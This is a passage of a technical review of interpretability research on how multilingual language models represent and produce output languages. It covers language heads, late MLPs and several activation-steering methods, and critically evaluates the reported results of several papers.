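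The table doesn't show that the last three MLPs do this alone, because holding the five before them fixed had nearly as strong an effect. Holding MLPs fixed is also a somewhat biased test of what they contribute, because an MLP fixed at its output from the German run still adds whatever it added in favour of "Kreis" in that run. The patched heads may fail because this contribution outweighs theirs, rather than because they depend on the MLPs.

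Another experiment avoids that problem. On a question about colours, the researchers replaced the late MLPs' outputs with their average over prompts in all four languages. The German and French answers then changed to English. This is better evidence that the model needs these MLPs to produce German and French words. It also fits Fierro and colleagues' finding that MLPs were mostly responsible for producing the answer in languages other than English.

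The late layers can also turn concepts that don't come from the image into words in the question's language. The researchers took the direction for an unrelated English noun and added it at layer 26 while the model was answering in German, French or Chinese. In the shape task, the model produced the noun's translation in the question's language in 74.6% of cases and the English noun in 4.6%. When they added the same direction after the language heads had acted, the model produced the English noun in 69.2% of cases and the translation in 3.8%.

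This makes the two explanations of the English phase harder to tell apart. A direction taken from an English word worked as a concept, so the late layers can start from something close to an English word, but that doesn't show that they normally do. If the concept FLOWER lies near the English word "flower" in the model's representation space, adding the word's direction would also move the state towards the concept.

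Smaller models separate the concept from the language less clearly. In the 4-billion-parameter version, patching 16 language heads changed the language in 93% of cases. In the 2-billion-parameter version, it did so in only 23.7%, and in 55.7% the model copied the source's answer, so the selected heads carried the concept along with the language. Anthropic reports that larger Claude models shared more circuitry between languages.

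### One vector, with uneven results

The researchers also combined the language heads' outputs into a single vector for each language. They averaged the heads' summed outputs over questions in that language and subtracted the average for English. They added this vector at layer 24 while the model was answering in English. The table shows how often the answer switched to each language.

| Test | French | Chinese | German |
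|---|---|---|---|
| Images, shape task | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Images, object task | 15% | 100% | 36% |
| Text-only prompts, shape task | 65% | 100% | 60% |
| Text-only prompts, object task | 0% | 100% | 7.1% |

Subtracting the vector from German and French runs always returned the answer to English. The results on text show that the vector isn't tied to images, at least for Chinese. Most interventions worked less well on the object task, which Gandikota and colleagues attribute to its answers often being several tokens long. Chinese was the only language besides English that appeared at the top of the gaze heads' readings. This may explain its consistent success, since a smaller change may be enough to make the model output the Chinese word.

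Removing the heads also affected the languages differently. When the 16 heads' outputs were set to zero in the shape task, 99.6% of German and 88.4% of French answers became English, but no Chinese answers did. The researchers traced this to the last prompt token, whose state already indicated by layer 8 that the conversation was in Chinese. Replacing that state with its English average had no effect by itself, but when the heads' outputs were also set to zero, 89% of Chinese answers became English. The heads therefore have a role in Chinese too, which ablating them alone did not reveal.

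### What happens to the English form

If the concept first looks like the English word "circle" and the answer is the German "Kreis", the model must somehow avoid outputting "circle". It might cancel the English form, outweigh it or leave it unused. The experiments give good evidence only against the last possibility.

The late layers use the English-looking form, or the concept that resembles it. The strongest evidence is that adding the direction for an English noun at layer 26 makes the model produce the noun's translation. Patching the gaze heads' outputs also supports this, since these outputs look English or Chinese under the lens but still determine the answer in German.

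Cancellation and outweighing are harder to separate. The lens curves of Wendler and colleagues show the English word's probability falling in the last layers, but a probability depends on the scores of all the other words. Suppose that an invented model has a residual stream with three dimensions, for the concept, English and Chinese. The output vector of "flower" is (2, 1, 0), that of "花" is (1, 0, 2), and there are no other words:

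| State | Score of "flower" | Score of "花" | Probability of "flower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer: (2, 2, 0) | 6 | 2 | 0.98 |
| English outweighed: (2, 2, 2.5) | 6 | 7 | 0.27 |
| English cancelled: (2, 0, 1.5) | 4 | 5 | 0.27 |

In the second row, the late layers add Chinese and leave the English component unchanged. In the third row, they remove the English component, so adding less Chinese is enough to produce the same probabilities.

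The rise in token energy is equally ambiguous. Wendler and colleagues interpret it as the model discarding information it doesn't need to predict the next token. However, the measure depends only on a state's direction, so it would also rise if the late layers added a large vector close to the answer's output vector without removing anything.

The experiments on Qwen3-VL narrow down when the conversion happens. German and French answers reverted to English without the language heads, so the English form must still have been strong enough to determine the output. A noun added late usually came out in English, so the remaining layers must have had too little opportunity to convert it. Neither result shows whether the conversion normally works by subtraction or by addition.

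Measuring what each late MLP adds to the English word's score before the softmax would help to show whether the model cancels the English form or outweighs it. A clearly negative contribution would indicate cancellation. If the English score stayed about the same while the German score rose above it, the model would be outweighing the English form. The final layer's normalization complicates the comparison because it rescales the whole state, so adding a large German component can lower the English score even if no MLP directly subtracts from it.

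## Steering the output language

Adding the outputs of language heads can change a model's output language. Most steering methods instead use a direction found by comparing whole residual-stream states in two languages. Many directions separate languages well, but only some of them control which language the model produces.

### Reading a language and controlling it

Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained linear probes to identify the language of a sentence from its last token, using sentences in English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 20% on the token embeddings, which is chance for five languages, then rose to 99.8% after the first layer and stayed high in the later layers. These results concern the language of a sentence the model has just read, and Kim and Lee left testing whether the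 model uses this information to future work.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares several ways of turning such information into a steering vector. The benchmark has 70 questions in 32 languages, which the model must answer in a given target language. The score is the harmonic mean of how often the answers are in the target language and how relevant they are, as rated by another language model. The table gives average scores for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

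| What the experimenter adds | Score |
|---|---|
| Average state in the target language minus average state in the source language | 84.5 |
| Direction used by a linear probe | 48.6 |
| Direction from linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | 23.6 |
| The state's own component along the 20 directions in which target-language text varies most | 15.1 |

The last method did badly perhaps because the ways in which Spanish texts differ from each other need not include what distinguishes Spanish from English. The LDA result is more surprising, because LDA looks specifically for a direction that separates the languages:

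```
v = Σ⁻¹ (m_target - m_other)
```

Here m is an average state and Σ describes how much states vary within each group. Suppose the averages of two languages differ by (4, 1) in an invented two-dimensional model, and the variances within each language are 16 and 0.01. LDA then gives (4/16, 1/0.01), or (0.25, 100). This vector points almost entirely along the second dimension, where the languages are ten standard deviations apart. It separates the languages very well, but it will hardly affect the output language if later layers choose it from the first dimension. The plain difference (4, 1) moves the state along both dimensions in the same proportion as the averages differ.

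The mean difference also failed for some languages. It scored 8.5 for Tibetan, 15.6 for Maltese and 32.9 for Georgian, while an English instruction to use the language scored 33.5, 68.7 and 80.3. So the model could write Maltese and Georgian reasonably well, but the vector didn't make it do so. Instructions scored lower than the vector on average, at 67.7, but that average includes an implausible 7.1 for English, so the comparison needs some caution.

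The best layer for steering may depend on more than how far apart the languages are. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (2025) recommends steering only the last two layers, where language differences are most concentrated. A language classifier using a single direction in the last layer was 96% to 100% accurate. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that the languages need to be separated at the steered layer but also share enough structure for the model to express the same content in either.

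### Moving a state along one axis

*Steering the Language Axis* tested control layer by layer in Qwen 3.5 2B, which has 24 layers, and Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which has 16. For each layer and language pair, the method starts with states from 20,000 pairs of translated sentences. Principal component analysis gives the 150 directions along which these states vary most, and the experimenter keeps the one that best separates the two languages. With d as this direction, scaled to length 1, the edit is

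```
h_new = h + α Δ d
```

where Δ is the average distance between the languages along d. With α = 1, an average English state moves to the average Chinese position on the axis. The prompts were mostly bare sentences from FLORES-200, to which the models replied with a comment.

Steering worked best in different layers for different language pairs:

| Model | Change of language | Most effective layers |
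|---|---|---|
| Qwen | English to Chinese | 17 to 23 |
| Qwen | English to Spanish | 5 to 7 and 17 to 21 |
| Qwen | Spanish to English | 12 to 17 |
| Llama | English to Chinese | 4 to 6 and 11 to 16 |
| Llama | English to Spanish | 4 to 10 and 14 to 16 |

At layer 17 of Qwen, steering with α = 3 raised the share of Chinese characters in replies to English prompts from 0 to 0.949. The same steering was much less effective at layer 12. The study doesn't report probe accuracy by layer, but Kim and Lee's probes scored close to 100% at almost every layer in several other models. If the same is true of Qwen, probe accuracy can't explain why steering works better at one layer than at another.

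Random directions of the same length had almost no effect in Qwen. At layer 18 with α = 5, the Chinese share was 0.994 with the language axis and 0.027 with a random direction. In Llama's late layers, random directions also changed the language somewhat. The last layer of each model was the easiest to steer, but steering it tended to produce repetitive text. Successful edits often moved the state by two or three times the natural gap between the languages, so the objection that injected vectors are unnaturally large applies here too.

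The ablation experiment sets a state's position on the axis to the average over both languages. When Qwen answered Chinese prompts, ablation had no effect in the early and middle layers, but in the last layer it lowered the Chinese share from 0.890 to 0.176. *Steering the Language Axis* suggests that removing one direction isn't enough because the model represents language redundantly. A simpler explanation may be that ablation moves the state too little. The average lies midway between the languages, so ablation moves a typical Chinese state only half the gap towards English, while the successful steering in the middle layers moved it about twice the gap.

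This also weakens the ablation's evidence that the model falls back on English when it loses the language signal. In the last layer, steering English states with α = 0.5 should move them to about the same midpoint, yet 98% of the characters then became Chinese. States near the midpoint seem to produce the language they didn't start from, though the average gap may not be accurate for these prompts.

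### What happens to the meaning

*Steering the Language Axis* describes the steered text as fluent and faithful in meaning, but it measures only language, repetition and variety. Some of the published samples contain errors. One Spanish reply begins with the misspelling "Esper que", and some replies steered from Spanish to English begin with "La statement". In another sample, Qwen's input is a Chinese sentence about Bob Dylan's Nobel Prize. The unsteered reply correctly confirms that he won, but the English reply after steering at layer 18 says he never did.

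The work also argues that language and behaviour are independent, because Llama refused a request in Spanish and still refused when steering changed the reply to English. The prompt was a harmless sentence about diabetic mice. In this example, at least, steering changed more than the language, since the English refusal mentioned the abuse of children, which the Spanish one didn't, and steering at layer 9 instead of layer 5 made the refusal disappear.

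Translation shows more clearly how much meaning is lost. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues, in *Improving SAE-based Language Steering with Prompting in Large Language Models*, steered Llama 3.1 8B with single features from sparse autoencoders. The prompt asked for a translation but named no target language. With the French feature, 99% of the outputs were in French, almost the same as when the prompt named French, but the BLEU score was 22.6 instead of 44.0. The scores for German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese also fell by about half or more.

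Steering was more useful when the prompt also named the language. Zwirner and colleagues asked questions about English passages and wanted the answers in German. The model answered in German 38% of the time with steering, 36% with an instruction to use German, and 84% with both. With both, 60% of answers were correct and in German, compared with 27% for either method alone.

### Overwriting a small set of dimensions

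*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) changes individual dimensions of the residual stream, meaning single numbers in the 4,096 or 5,120 that make up a state. It selects them from only 50 sentences in one of two ways:

- **With translations:** average the final-layer states over the target-language sentences and over their English translations, then compare the two averages.
- **Without translations:** use only the target-language sentences, and compare their average state in the final layer with their average in a middle layer, where the logit lens tends to show English.

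In both cases, the experimenter keeps the 400 dimensions with the largest absolute differences. With m as the final-layer average for the target language, the edit at a chosen layer is

```
h_new[i] = α m[i]    for the 400 selected dimensions
h_new[i] = h[i]      for all others
```

This replaces the old values instead of adding to them. In Llama 2 7B, the best setting was layer 19 with α = 0.4. Hidden states have smaller norms at that layer than in the final layer, so the final-layer averages have to be scaled down.

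The test used the same kind of prompt as Zwirner and colleagues, with English sentences to translate into French, German, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese. The prompt supplied the operation, so the edit only had to supply the output language. The comparison included two earlier methods that change MLP neurons. One, by Kojima and colleagues, replaces the activations of neurons that predict the language well. The other, by Tang and colleagues, switches neurons on or off according to how selectively they respond to particular languages. These are the results for Llama 2 13B:

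| Method | Outputs in the target language | BLEU on those outputs | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Kojima and colleagues | 47.4% | 12.2 | 5.80 |
| Neurons, Tang and colleagues | 63.7% | 22.4 | 14.23 |
| 400 dimensions, with translations | 96.3% | 18.1 | 17.40 |

*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* claims gains of up to 12.69 and 5.87 points over the two neuron methods. These gains are in the score in the table's last column, which is the product of success in changing the language and translation quality. The table itself shows gains of 11.60 and 3.17. The larger figures match lower scores for the neuron methods implied elsewhere in the paper. The table also gives identical Japanese results for the two neuron methods, which may be a copying error.

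The new method's advantage over Tang and colleagues' neuron method comes entirely from producing the right language more often. When the neuron method did produce the right language, its translations had higher BLEU scores. But each method's BLEU score covers only its own successes, so the neuron method may have succeeded mainly on easier sentences. In Llama 2 7B, the best version of the new method led by only 0.83 points.

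Editing more dimensions, or editing them more strongly, generally made the model switch languages more reliably but translate worse. In one Chinese example, a strong edit made the model translate "chain store" word by word instead of using the normal Chinese term.

The selected dimensions overlap between languages. Chinese and Japanese shared 193 of their 400, and French and Spanish shared 152, while two random selections of 400 from 4,096 dimensions would share about 39. The values written into the dimensions must therefore carry much of the information about which language to use, just as one language head can write different vectors for French and Japanese. A useful control would overwrite 400 other dimensions with the target language's averages. Without it, the results show that changing the selected dimensions is enough to change the language, but not that language information is confined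 to them.

### English demonstrations and a query in another language

Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, used a language vector for a different purpose: to improve answers when the demonstrations are in English and the query is in another language. Their main test used MGSM, a set of mathematical word problems, with six English demonstrations that included written reasoning. For a German query, the prompt had this form:

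```
Question: [English]   Answer: [English reasoning]   Final answer: [number]
... five more English demonstrations ...
Question: [German]    Answer:
```

To compute the vector at layer t, they ran parallel English and target-language texts, each made of six questions with answers, and averaged the states over all tokens in a text. With N pairs of texts, the vector is

```
v(t) = 1/N Σ [ h_i,target(t) - h_i,English(t) ]
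h_new(t) = h(t) + α v(t)
```

They added the vector to the tokens of the demonstrations, the query, the boundary between the two, or the whole prompt. For each of 12 languages, they used 83 problems to compute the vector, 83 to choose the layer, strength and position, and 84 for the final test.

They then replaced each language's vector with that of the nearest or farthest language, judged by vector similarity, or with a random vector. The replacements had the same length as the original, and they searched for the best settings for each in the same way. The table gives average accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

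| Vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.01% |
| The language's own | 65.87% |
| Nearest language's | 63.59% |
| Random | 62.43% |
| Farthest language's | 62.10% |

The search covered 96 combinations of layer, strength and position, so it may find a setting where almost any disturbance helps. The random vectors control for this. They gained 1.4 points, so only 3.4 of the 4.9 points gained with the language's own vector depend on its direction. They were also just as long as that vector, so its length can't explain the 3.4 points.

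The 12 test sets contain 1,008 problems in total. The own-language vector led the random one by about 35 problems and was ahead in 10 of 12 languages. The order of the other vectors is less certain. The nearest language's vector led the random one by about 12 problems, and the random vector led the farthest language's by only about three. The results support an effect of the correct direction, but they don't show that a distant language's vector is worse than a random one.

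Higher accuracy also doesn't show that the output language changed. The final answer is a number, and the demonstrations show reasoning in English even when the query is in German or Basque, so a model could solve more problems while still writing everything in English. Kirtane and Huang didn't measure the output language, but they found that the unsteered model could predict the steered answers almost as well as the normal ones. This would be somewhat surprising if steering had often switched the reasoning out of English.

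The vector may instead help the model apply English demonstrations to a query in another language. Adding it to the demonstrations worked best on average of the four positions. Having the model translate the demonstrations into the query's language gave 66.07% accuracy, almost the same as steering. Both results fit the idea that the vector makes the demonstrations' representations more like the query's before they reach later layers.

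*CLaS-Bench* also used a mean difference between languages in the same model, and this usually changed the language of the answer. The two results don't contradict each other, because the experiments used different texts to compute the vector and different prompts, layers and strengths. Recording the language of each solution in Kirtane and Huang's experiment would show whether their vector changes how the model uses the prompt, the language it writes in, or both.
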